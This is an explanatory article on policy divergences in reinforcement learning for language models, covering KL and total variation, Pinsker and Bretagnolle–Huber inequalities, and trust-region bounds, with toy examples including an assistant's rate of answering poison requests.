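# Does a small divergence between successive policies guarantee a small change in behavior?

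## Policies, divergences and three meanings of behavior change

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system on scores instead of worked examples. The system takes an action, a reward function scores the result, and an update to the system's parameters makes high-scoring actions more probable. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, for instance to make a model better at mathematics or more reluctant to help with harmful requests. A training run consists of many such updates, and several widely used methods limit how much each update, or the whole run, can change the probabilities of the system's actions. They measure this change with a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive when they differ.

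Whether a small divergence means a small change in behavior depends on what counts as behavior. A small enough divergence limits how much the average reward and the probability of any given output can change, though the limits are often loose. But a divergence averaged over all of a system's traffic puts no useful limit on how much the response to one rare kind of request can change. Both results follow from elementary properties of probability distributions.

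### A language model as a policy

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation, or state. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the method known as TRPO, uses the usual general setting, in which a system repeatedly draws an action from its policy, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

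A language model fits this description almost exactly. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the new state is the old one with the token appended. The reward arrives only when the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *CPGD* (2025) lists both this token-by-token view and another in which the prompt is the only state and the whole response is a single action. The model is the same either way, but the first view leads to token-level divergence, measured at one next-token choice, and the second to sequence-level divergence, measured between distributions over whole responses.

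To illustrate the difference, suppose that one in a thousand prompts to a toy assistant asks for instructions for making a poison. With its first token, the assistant either refuses, which ends the response, or complies. If it complies, its second token determines whether the instructions are full or vague. An update leaves the assistant's responses to the other 999 prompts unchanged and changes the probabilities for this one as follows.

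| On a request for poison instructions | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| First token complies | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Second token gives full instructions, after complying | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Whole response: refusal | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Whole response: full instructions | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Whole response: vague instructions | 0.05 | 0.04 |

### Total variation and KL divergence

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1, and for distributions p and q it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

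TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

TV includes a factor of one half because probabilities sum to one. Any probability that some outcomes gain, others lose, so adding up the absolute differences counts each change twice. The event with the largest difference in probability consists of all the outcomes that became more likely. For the toy assistant's first token, TV is 0.10. For its whole response, TV is 0.11, which is the increase in the probability of full instructions, since no other outcome became more likely.

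Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, offer a helpful reading: if the first policy is in fact choosing the actions, KL is the amount of evidence for that fact, as against the second policy, that an observer should expect to see. For the first token,

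KL(old‖new) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.037 nats

KL(new‖old) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044 nats

The two directions of KL divergence differ slightly here, but the difference can be arbitrarily large. If the old policy had never complied and the new one complied a tenth of the time, KL(old‖new) would be only 0.105 nats, while KL(new‖old) would be infinite because the old policy gave compliance zero probability. In general, KL(new‖old) is most sensitive to behavior that the new policy has taken up, and KL(old‖new) to behavior that it has dropped.

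It matters which KL divergence a method limits. TRPO limits KL(old‖new) at each update. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, penalizes KL(new‖reference), where the reference is a fixed earlier version of the model being trained. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines both in a single formula for standard RLHF training, one as a penalty and one as a constraint. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that swapping the arguments of the penalty changes the policy that training converges to.

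The literature is inconsistent about the direction of the KL divergence. Han and Hu write TRPO's constraint with the arguments in the opposite order from the original TRPO paper. He et al. use "forward" for penalties that *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) labels reverse KL. The order of the arguments is therefore a safer guide than the name.

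### From single tokens to whole responses

Three facts connect these quantities to each other and to reward.

By the chain rule, sequence-level KL is the expected sum of the token-level KLs along the response. A response's probability is a product over tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The expectation then weights each token-level term by how often the first policy reaches that point. In the toy case, the second token's KL(old‖new) is 0.223 nats, but the old policy reaches that token only a tenth of the time, so the sequence-level KL is 0.037 + 0.1 × 0.223 ≈ 0.059 nats. For KL(new‖old), the weights come from the new policy, which complies, and so reaches the second token, twice as often, and the total is 0.083 nats.

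Neural language models have too many possible responses for anyone to compute the full sum. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) describe the usual alternative in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, which is to sample some responses, average their log ratios, and report the mean over a set of prompts. A reported KL is therefore usually an estimate of an average over prompts. The simplest such estimate is so noisy that it is sometimes negative, although true KL never is.

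By the data-processing inequality, summarizing the outputs cannot increase the divergence. If an observer records only whether the toy assistant complied, the KL falls from 0.059 to 0.037 nats. The inequality follows from the chain rule, because the full KL is the KL of the summary plus the expected KL of whatever the summary leaves out, which cannot be negative. The same holds for TV, since any event defined on the summary is also an event on the full response. A limit on sequence-level divergence therefore also applies to the result of every yes-or-no test on the responses, including tests nobody has thought of yet.

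The third meaning of behavior change is a change in an average. The mean of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most the TV. The change in the mean is a sum of probability differences, each multiplied by the quantity's value. This sum is largest when the value is 1 wherever probability rose and 0 wherever it fell, and it then equals the TV. Suppose the reward is 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for vague instructions and 0 for full ones. Mean reward on poison requests then falls from 0.925 to 0.820, a drop of 0.105, just under the TV of 0.11. The bound grows in proportion to the quantity's range, so bounds on quantities that run from −1 to 1 include a factor of 2.

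### From KL to probabilities

Training methods mostly limit KL, while the cap on rewards and events is in terms of TV, so the guarantees need a conversion. Pinsker's inequality is the standard one:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a proof that uses little beyond the facts above. Suppose two coins land heads with probabilities p and q. As q moves away from p, the KL between them grows at a rate of |q − p| / (q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is never more than ¼, that rate is at least 4|q − p|, and integrating from p to q gives a KL of at least 2(q − p)². For any two distributions and any event, we can define a pair of coins that land heads with the probabilities the two distributions give the event. By data processing, the KL between the coins is no larger than the KL between the distributions, so the two probabilities differ by at most √(KL/2),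 where KL is the divergence between the distributions.

The constant cannot be improved. For a fair coin and a very slightly biased one, the two sides nearly coincide. The square root therefore has to stay, and it is costly: a KL of 0.0001 nats sounds negligible, yet it allows a shift of 0.007 in the probability of some event. Cutting the allowed shift by a factor of ten takes a KL a hundred times smaller. (Schulman and colleagues used the weaker relation TV² ≤ KL, which loses another factor of √2.)

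Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous once the KL reaches 2 nats, because it then only guarantees that TV is at most 1, which is true of any two distributions. A thousand-token response reaches 2 nats with an average of only 0.002 nats per token.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality covers that range:

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

Its proof starts from the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities over all outcomes. This sum equals 1 − TV, and the sum of the larger probabilities equals 1 + TV. Canonne uses the Cauchy–Schwarz and Jensen inequalities to show that the product of these sums, 1 − TV², is at least exp(−KL), and rearranging gives the result.

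| KL (nats) | Pinsker: TV at most | Bretagnolle–Huber: TV at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.930 |
| 5 | vacuous | 0.997 |
| 10 | vacuous | 0.99998 |

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound on the change in an event's probability up to a divergence of about 1.594 nats, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality does so beyond that. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is never strictly vacuous, but a bound of 0.997 is of very little use.

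A large KL does not prove a large change, because neither inequality bounds KL from above in terms of TV. For example, if the old policy did something once in a thousand times and the new one never does it, TV is 0.001 but KL(old‖new) is infinite.

### Small steps do not add up

TV, unlike KL, obeys the triangle inequality. If each of n updates moves a distribution by a TV of at most 0.01, the final distribution is within a TV of n × 0.01 of the original.

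Cohen and colleagues illustrate the point with coins. A trusted coin never lands heads. A base coin, which imitates it, lands heads once in 200 tosses, so KL(trusted‖base) is only about 0.005 nats. If a proposed coin is identical to the base coin, the KL between those two is zero, but KL(proposed‖trusted) is infinite because the proposed coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does. It remains infinite however closely the base coin imitates the trusted one, unless the imitation is perfect. Their concern is that a policy can stay close in KL to a reference model that learned to predict trustworthy people without staying close to the people themselves.

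Part of the problem in that example is asymmetry, since KL(base‖trusted) is already infinite. But even when every KL is finite and measured in the same direction, the total can exceed the sum of the steps. For coins that land heads with probability 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the KL is 0.020 nats for the first step and 0.023 for the second, which sum to 0.043. The KL from the first coin to the third is 0.087, about twice that sum. For small shifts, KL grows with the square of the shift, so ten equal steps that shift the probability the same way give roughly a hundred times the KL of one step.

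A limit on the divergence between successive policies does not by itself limit the change over a whole run. Converting each update's divergence to total variation (TV) and adding the results gives a bound on the total shift, but the bound is weak because the conversion takes a square root. With 0.0001 nats allowed per update, the bound passes 1, the largest possible TV, at the 142nd update.

### What changed, and where

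In the toy case, "change in behavior" could refer to any of these quantities. We assume that the 999 ordinary prompts always earn a reward of 1 and never lead to poison instructions.

| Sense of behavior change | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all traffic | 0.999925 | 0.999820 |
| Probability of an output event: full poison instructions, over all traffic | 0.00005 | 0.00016 |
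| Response to an input class: probability of full instructions, given a poison request | 0.05 | 0.16 |

All three rows describe the same update. Average reward hardly changed. The probability of the output event rose by only about one in ten thousand, but that more than tripled it. For anyone who sends a poison request, the chance of getting full instructions rose by eleven percentage points.

The divergence is similarly ambiguous, because its value depends on how it is summarized over situations. The average sequence-level KL(old‖new) over all prompts is 0.000059 nats. The maximum over prompts is 0.059, a thousand times larger. The maximum over single token choices is 0.223, larger again because it is not weighted by how seldom the old policy reaches the second token. TRPO's theory relies on a maximum over states, but its practical algorithm limits an average.

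The maximum KL cannot be calculated from the average. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* with a simple example. Suppose two policies differ by 1 nat in a single context that occurs with probability p, and agree everywhere else. The maximum token-level KL is 1 however small p is, while the sequence-level KL equals p and approaches zero as the context becomes rarer.

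## The performance-difference identity and the trust-region bound

Developers choosing an update have samples only from the old policy, so they must use those to predict how much reward the new policy will earn. Trust-region theory bounds the error in that prediction. It starts from the performance-difference identity, an exact formula for the difference in reward between two policies. Later work mostly takes the identity from *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), although the MIT lecture slides *Advanced policy space methods* (Wu, 2024) also credit a 1997 paper by Burnetas and Katehakis.

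### An exact formula for the difference

The usual measure of a policy's performance in this theory is its expected discounted return, J. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, these weights sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the return behaves roughly like a sum over 100 steps. Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon.

Let V(s) be the old policy's expected return from state s onward. The advantage A(s, a) is what the system gains, on average, by taking action a once in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. It equals the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. The identity adds up the old policy's advantages along trajectories that the new policy generates:

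J(new) − J(old) = E_new[ Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

If we substitute the definition of the advantage, step t contributes γᵗrₜ + γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗV(sₜ). The middle term of each step cancels the last term of the next, which leaves the sum of discounted rewards minus V(s₀). Under the new policy, the sum of discounted rewards averages J(new), and V(s₀) averages J(old) because both policies start from the same states.

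The identity can be checked on the toy assistant, with no discounting. Its reward on a poison request was 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for vague instructions and 0 for full ones, and the old policy averaged 0.925. Under the old policy, complying leads to an average reward of 0.25, so complying has an advantage of −0.675 and refusing has one of 0.075. The new policy complies 20% of the time, so its expected advantage at the first token is 0.8 × 0.075 − 0.2 × 0.675 = −0.075. At the second token, full instructions have an advantage of −0.25 and vague ones 0.25. The new policy writes full instructions 80% of the time there, for an expected advantage of −0.15. It reaches that token in 20% of responses, so this adds −0.03. The total is −0.105, which equals the change in average reward from 0.925 to 0.820.

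### Replacing the new policy's states with the old policy's

The calculation used how often the *new* policy reaches the second token, which is 20%. In a real system, such frequencies can be learned only by running the new policy, so an optimizer comparing many candidate policies would have to run each one. Schulman and colleagues give this as the reason the identity is hard to optimize directly.

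Their remedy, which follows Kakade and Langford, is to keep the new policy's actions but average over the states that the old policy visits. Write Ā(s) for the expected advantage of the new policy's action in state s. The surrogate objective is

L(new) = J(old) + E_old[ Σ γᵗ Ā(sₜ) ]

In the toy case, the surrogate gives the second token a weight of 10% instead of 20%. It predicts a change of −0.075 − 0.015 = −0.090, which understates the true loss by 0.015. That error is the change in how often the assistant reaches the second token (0.10) times the expected advantage there (0.15). The error has the same structure in the general case. For language models, Li and colleagues write it as a sum over tokens, where each term is the average expected advantage over the new policy's contexts minus the average of the same expected advantage over the old policy's contexts.

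The surrogate and the true return have the same value and gradient at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the return. But the gradient doesn't determine how small the step must be. According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, one policy's action values are a good guide to another policy's performance when the two visit similar states. A bound therefore requires a measure of how similar those states are.

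### Bounding the error

Schulman and colleagues prove the bound by running the two policies side by side on shared random numbers. If the total variation distance between their action distributions is at most α in every state, their random draws can be matched, or coupled, so that both policies pick the same action in any given state with probability at least 1 − α.

1. In any single state, the expected advantage Ā is small. The old policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so Ā comes entirely from draws on which the policies disagree. Those have probability at most α, and on each of them the two advantages differ by at most 2ε, where ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. So |Ā| ≤ 2αε.
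2. The chance that the two runs have disagreed at least once before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, or roughly tα. Until they disagree they are in the same state and the surrogate makes no error.
3. Once they have disagreed, the two averages of Ā can lie at opposite ends of its range, 4αε apart. The error at step t is therefore at most 4αε × [1 − (1 − α)ᵗ].
4. Discounting these errors and adding them over all steps gives at most 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

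The error grows with the square of α because it arises only when the two policies disagree at least twice. The surrogate accounts correctly for the first disagreement but leaves out what the new policy does differently afterwards. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive an exact expression for this error in language models. Each term is the change in one token's likelihood ratio multiplied by the change in the likelihood ratio of everything after it, so the term is zero if either is unchanged. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same quantity as the error from leaving the later tokens' likelihood ratio out of the surrogate.

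The horizon also enters the bound twice, because a longer horizon has more steps at which an error can occur and more chances for the policies to have disagreed before the later steps.

### Three published bounds

Kakade and Langford proved the original bound for one kind of update. Their method, conservative policy iteration, mixes the old policy with a candidate: at each step the system follows the candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. If 𝔸 is the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, then

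J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [ 𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

Here ε is the candidate's largest expected advantage, in absolute value, in any state. The first term is the gain the surrogate predicts, and the second is the allowance for error. The bound also gives a step size that guarantees improvement. Kakade and Langford measure return as a weighted average of rewards between 0 and R, and on that scale α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a candidate with an average advantage of 0.1, the updated policy follows the candidate on one step in 4,000 and gains at least 0.00125.

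Few people train mixtures of neural networks, and Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any update by letting α be the maximum TV over states. Since TV² ≤ KL, they could state it as

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × max KL(old‖new), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

where ε is now the largest absolute advantage over all states and actions. Pinsker's inequality would halve C. It also bounds TV by the KL in either direction, so, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the theorem holds with KL(new‖old) as well. (Restatements differ in their constants: Qi and colleagues print a 2 in the TV form where the original has a 4.)

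Maximizing the right-hand side of the bound at each step gives an algorithm whose return never falls. At the old policy, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals J(old). The maximum is therefore at least J(old), and the new policy's true return is at least as high as that maximum. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the steps would be very small with the C that the theory recommends, so the practical method limits the KL divergence instead of penalizing it.

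The maximum over states is a problem of its own. Li, Clavette and He (2021), in *An Analytical Update Rule for General Policy Optimization*, object that it can be extremely large even if the two policies are very close in most states. Nobody can measure it, either, when the system has visited only some of the states. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced it with an average, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used the result to train simulated robots under safety constraints. The bound is

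J(new) ≥ L(new) − 2γε′/(1 − γ)² × average TV

with the average taken over the states that the old policy visits, and ε′ the largest absolute value of Ā(s) in any state.

The proof treats the two factors from the toy example separately. The surrogate's error is at most ε′/(1 − γ) times the total difference between the two policies' state distributions. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average TV, because the distributions start to differ only when the policies choose different actions in a state that the old policy would have reached, and the effects last for about one effective horizon. Pinsker's inequality bounds the average TV by the square root of half the average KL.

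| Bound | Updates covered | Measure of change | Maximum in the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | Mixtures of the old policy and a candidate | Mixing weight α, squared | Candidate's expected advantage, over states |
| TRPO | Any | Maximum KL over states | Advantage, over states and actions |
| Achiam and colleagues | Any | Average TV over the old policy's states | New policy's expected advantage, over states |

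The average version also applies to the practical form of TRPO, which limits an average KL to δ. Keeping the old policy is always allowed and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the update that maximizes the surrogate has a gain of at least zero. The return can then fall by at most √(2δ)γε′/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the settings that Schulman and colleagues used for their simulated robots, this bound is about 1,400ε′. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100, so the guarantee is vacuous unless ε′ is below about 0.07.

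### What the premises demand

All of these bounds multiply a divergence by the size of an advantage, so they require advantages to be bounded. For a language model that receives one score per response, no advantage can exceed the range of the score. When a task gives a reward at every step, a single bad action can lose all later reward, so the largest possible advantage grows with the horizon. Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*, rewrite the TRPO bound in terms of the largest reward, which gives a penalty that grows with the cube of the effective horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty can exceed the entire return once the TV in a single state passes 0.005.

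The bound also assumes discounting. Language models are usually trained without it (γ = 1), which makes the coefficient C infinite. Versions of the bound for a fixed number of steps avoid this, but *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that its constant grows with the square of the horizon in both the discounted and fixed-length settings, which matters a great deal for responses of thousands of tokens.

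The average-divergence bound still depends on a worst case, because ε′ is a maximum over all states, including those the old policy hardly ever visits. These states must be included because the new policy may visit them much more often. Suppose the old policy opens a response with some unusual phrase once in a million times, and the new policy does so 1% of the time. After that phrase, the old policy continues harmlessly and gets a reward of 1, while the new policy always continues with something harmful and gets 0. All other responses get 1. The phrase itself has an advantage of zero, since the old policy still gets 1 after it. The surrogate weights the harmful continuation by the old policy's one-in-a-million chance of using the phrase, so it predicts almost no change, but the actual loss is 0.01.

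The bound holds in this case only because ε′ = 1. Multiplying the average TV, about 0.01, by 1 gives a limit larger than the error. Replacing ε′ with the average of |Ā| over the old policy's contexts, which is about one in a million, would make the limit hundreds of thousands of times too small. So the bound based on average divergence still depends on a worst case, which is now in the coefficient and just as hard to measure. Achiam calls estimating ε the only challenge in applying the method. A worst-case value may make the steps too small, and a heuristic one may let performance fall.

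Later refinements have not removed this maximum. Li, Clavette and He prove a bound that uses the average KL(new‖old) without a square root, and describe it as tighter than its predecessors. Its coefficient, γ²ε/(1 − γ)⁴, still contains the largest advantage over all states and actions. At γ = 0.99 the coefficient is about 2,500 times TRPO's C, so the bound is tighter than TRPO's only if the maximum KL is at least that many times the average.

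Schulman and colleagues also assume that the advantages are known exactly. In practice developers estimate them, often with another neural network. Achiam corrects the bound by adding to the penalty, in each state, twice the TV multiplied by the largest error in the estimated advantage of any action. Errors in the estimates therefore have little effect if the policy barely changes. But the largest error may well be for an action that is not in the samples, in which case the correction cannot be calculated from them. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no variant of conservative policy iteration with approximated values yet guarantees improvement at each step.

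The last premise is common support, which means that the old policy has some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Developers usually estimate the surrogate by sampling actions from the old policy and weighting each advantage by its likelihood ratio, which gives the right average only if this premise holds. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* states the premise before deriving anything. A finite KL(new‖old) guarantees common support, but a limit on KL(old‖new) does not, because KL(old‖new) can stay small even when the new policy takes an action that the old one never takes.

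Kakade and Langford's sampling procedure avoids the problem by choosing the action to test uniformly at random from all available actions, regardless of the old policy's probabilities. This is practical for a robot with a handful of moves, but much less so for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. It also requires that trying a disastrous action be acceptable.

### Surrogate error and total change

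The data-processing argument in the previous section gave a much simpler bound. If the reward for a whole response lies between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most the sequence-level TV. This bound doesn't require a surrogate, advantages or any assumption about which states the old policy visits. It limits the change in average reward, while the trust-region bounds limit the error in predicting that change.

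Only the trust-region bounds can certify an improvement. If the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.05 and its error is at most 0.02, the return rises by at least 0.03. The TV guarantee would allow a rise or a fall of the same size. On the other hand, a small surrogate error is no evidence of a small change, since the surrogate may correctly predict a large one. And the TV guarantee covers the probability of any output event as well as the reward, whereas a trust-region bound covers only the quantity whose advantages went into it. (Achiam and colleagues apply theirs a second time, to a safety cost, for this reason.)

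The two limits also scale differently. If the TV is at most α at each of T steps, the sequence-level TV is at most Tα by the coupling argument. For a total reward between 0 and 1, the change in expected reward is therefore also at most Tα, while the surrogate's error is at most 2T(T − 1)α² by the undiscounted trust-region bound in Li and colleagues. With T = 100 and α = 0.001, the change is at most 0.1 and the surrogate's error at most 0.02, so the surrogate adds information. Once Tα passes about one half, the limit on the error is larger than the limit on the change.

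### A task with a fatal action

Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, and the reward is 1 per step until the system takes a fatal action and 0 from then on. The old policy never takes the fatal action, so its total reward is 100. The new policy is identical except that it takes the fatal action with probability 1% at each step.

At every step the TV is 0.01 and KL(old‖new) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Schulman and colleagues limited the average KL to 0.01 in all their experiments, so this is an update of ordinary size. Yet the new policy completes all 100 steps with probability only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366. Its expected return is 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62.8, a loss of about 37%.

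| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual change in return | −37.2 |
| Change predicted by the surrogate, with exact advantages | −50.5 |
| Change predicted by the surrogate, with advantages sampled from the old policy | 0 |
| Trust-region limit on the surrogate's error | 146 |
| Limit on the change, from the sequence-level TV of 0.634 | 63.4 |
| Limit on the change, from the sequence-level KL(old‖new) of 1.005 nats | 70.9 |

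With exact advantages, the surrogate overestimates the loss. The agent survives every step under the old policy, so the surrogate counts the new policy's risk of a fatal action at all 100 steps, including those the agent would not survive to reach under the new policy. The trust-region bound on this error, found by summing the per-step bounds in the proof, is 146. This is larger than the whole return, so the theorem holds but does not rule out any possible change in return.

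The more serious failure is the estimate of zero. In the old policy's samples every action is a safe one, and its advantage is zero because the old policy always takes it. Weighting zero by a likelihood ratio of 0.99 still gives zero, so the new policy looks exactly as good as the old one. Neither more samples nor a different estimator fixes this. Weighting the returns instead of the advantages happens to give −50.5 here, but only because that method in effect assigns a return of zero to any action it has no data on. It would predict the same loss if the new action were perfectly harmless. The old policy would have generated the same data whether the new action was harmful or harmless, so no calculation on those data can distinguish the two cases.

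The samples are enough to detect the divergence, however. Anyone with both policies can compute the likelihood ratio of each sampled trajectory, which is 0.366 every time, and conclude that the new policy puts 63% of its probability on trajectories the old policy never produces. By the direct guarantee, up to 63% of the return could then be lost, even though the sampled surrogate shows no change. Achiam and colleagues constrain KL(new‖old), which is infinite here, so their constraint would rule out the update.

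The estimate would still be unreliable in practice if the policies had common support. If the old policy took the fatal action once in a million steps, the sampled surrogate would be correct on average. But the action would appear in only about one of every 10,000 episodes, with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 when it did. Almost every batch would still show no loss, and the rare batch that included the action would show far too large a loss. KL(new‖old) would now be finite, at about 0.08 nats per step, eight times the KL in the other direction. Samples from the new policy would reveal the problem immediately, since 63 episodes in 100 would end early, but the developers would get those samples only after making the update.

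Sampling from a policy can miss rewards as easily as disasters. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, a policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. They attribute the problem to the objective itself, which is barely affected by what a policy does in states it is unlikely to visit. Their solution was to start episodes from a broad spread of states instead of the usual starting point, so that rarely visited states carry weight in the average.

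## How tight the bounds are for long sequences

For responses of thousands of tokens, the published bounds on the surrogate's error are usually vacuous, meaning they are too large to rule anything out. Most are also loose, meaning no pair of policies that meets a bound's conditions comes close to reaching it. A better proof could lower a loose bound without new assumptions. A tight bound, which some pair does come close to reaching, can still be vacuous.

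### Where the looseness comes from

The coefficient C that Schulman and colleagues put in front of the maximum KL is 39,600ε at γ = 0.99, where ε is the largest advantage. A maximum KL of 0.01 nats therefore gives a penalty of 396ε. The coefficient is this large mainly because it includes the square of the effective horizon, 100² = 10,000. If the effective horizon were 4,096 steps, a moderate length for a language model's response, the coefficient would be about 67 million times ε.

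Part of that quadratic growth is an artifact of the proof. The proof bounds the probability that the policies have disagreed before step t by roughly tα, which exceeds 1 after about 1/α steps. A probability can't exceed 1, but the proof still adds the excess to the total bound.

Using the maximum divergence over situations treats every token as if it changed as much as the one that changed most. Li and colleagues describe how inaccurate this can be in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks are used and cut a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. One such token sets the maximum for the whole response, even if the policies barely differ anywhere else.

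The bound also uses the largest possible advantage, 1, at every token, but advantages cannot all be that large when each response receives a single reward between 0 and 1. Under the old policy, the advantages at successive tokens are uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to the variance of the reward, which is at most ¼. Over 4,096 tokens, the root-mean-square advantage is therefore at most 0.008.

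Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound further when a developer limits KL instead of TV. In the task with a fatal action, the TV at each step was 0.01, but applying Pinsker's inequality to the KL shows only that it was at most 0.071. The bound squares this figure, so the error limit is about 50 times larger than it would be using the actual TV. Li and colleagues note that Pinsker's inequality is tight when the change is spread evenly over the vocabulary and loose when it is concentrated in a few tokens.

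### Bounds for a fixed number of tokens

Qi and colleagues drop the discount factor and derive bounds for responses of at most T tokens with one reward R, whose absolute value is at most ξ. Writing ρₜ for the likelihood ratio of token t, they start from an exact identity:

J(new) − J(old) = L′ − Δ

L′ = E_old[ R Σ (ρₜ − 1) ]

Δ = E_old[ R Σ (ρₜ − 1)(1 − ρₜ₊₁ρₜ₊₂⋯ρ_T) ]

L′ is the change the surrogate predicts, and Δ is the correction. With two tokens, the identity comes from writing ρ₁ρ₂ − 1 as (ρ₁ − 1)ρ₂ + (ρ₂ − 1). The surrogate replaces the factor ρ₂ in the first term with 1.

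In the toy assistant, only vague instructions contribute to Δ, because refusals have no second token and full instructions have zero reward. The old policy writes vague instructions 5% of the time, their reward is 0.5, and the two likelihood ratios are 2 and 0.4. So Δ = 0.05 × 0.5 × (2 − 1) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.015, which is the error found earlier.

To bound Δ, Qi and colleagues use the fact that the average size of ρₜ − 1 is twice the TV at token t. The average size of the other factor is twice the TV between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response. If no token's TV exceeds α, the TV over the rest of the response is at most (T − t)α, and adding up the terms gives

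J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′ − 2ξT(T − 1)α²

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) derives a version with a separate TV limit for each position, which reduces to the same quadratic form when all the limits are equal.

Since TV never exceeds 1, Qi and colleagues can also replace the TV over the rest of the response with 1. This gives a penalty that is linear in length and contains no maximum:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′ − 4ξ Σ E_old[TVₜ]

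The penalty depends on the sum of TV over tokens, so doubling the response length at the same average TV per token doubles the penalty. Qi and colleagues recommend the quadratic form for very small updates and the linear form for larger updates or longer responses. If every token has a TV of α, the linear form is smaller than the quadratic form when (T − 1)α exceeds 2.

However, the linear form can never guarantee an improvement. Each token's contribution to L′ is a sum of probability differences multiplied by expected rewards of at most ξ, so it is at most 2ξ times that token's TV. The predicted gain is therefore at most half the penalty, and the right-hand side cannot be positive. The linear form also never gives a smaller limit on losses than the direct guarantee from the first section. Qi and colleagues prove that the sequence-level TV is at most the same sum of per-token TVs, so the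 average reward can fall by at most 2ξ times that sum.

### A response of 4,096 tokens

Li and colleagues work through a response of 4,096 tokens with a reward between 0 and 1. They suppose that KL(old‖new) is at most 0.0001 nats at every token in every context, where a context is the prompt plus the tokens so far. By Pinsker's inequality, the TV at each token is at most 0.0071. The quadratic bound, which they call the classical bound, then limits the surrogate's error to

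4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677

The reward cannot change by more than 1, so this limit excludes nothing.

The improved bounds mostly keep the structure of the classical proof. The error at each token is at most the product of a constant, the largest expected advantage at that token, and the total variation distance (TV) between the contexts that the two policies reach. The classical proof bounds this TV by adding 0.0071 for every earlier token. The sum reaches 29 by the last token, though a TV can't exceed 1. Capping it at 1 gives the Coupling bound, which is 113.8.

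The Pinsker-Marginal bound adds up KLs instead. By the chain rule, the KL between the context distributions before the last token is at most 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.41 nats. Pinsker's inequality, applied once, then bounds the TV between them at 0.45. Because the square root is taken only once, after summing, this TV bound grows with the square root of the length, and the whole error bound, which comes to 35.0, grows as T^(3/2) instead of T².

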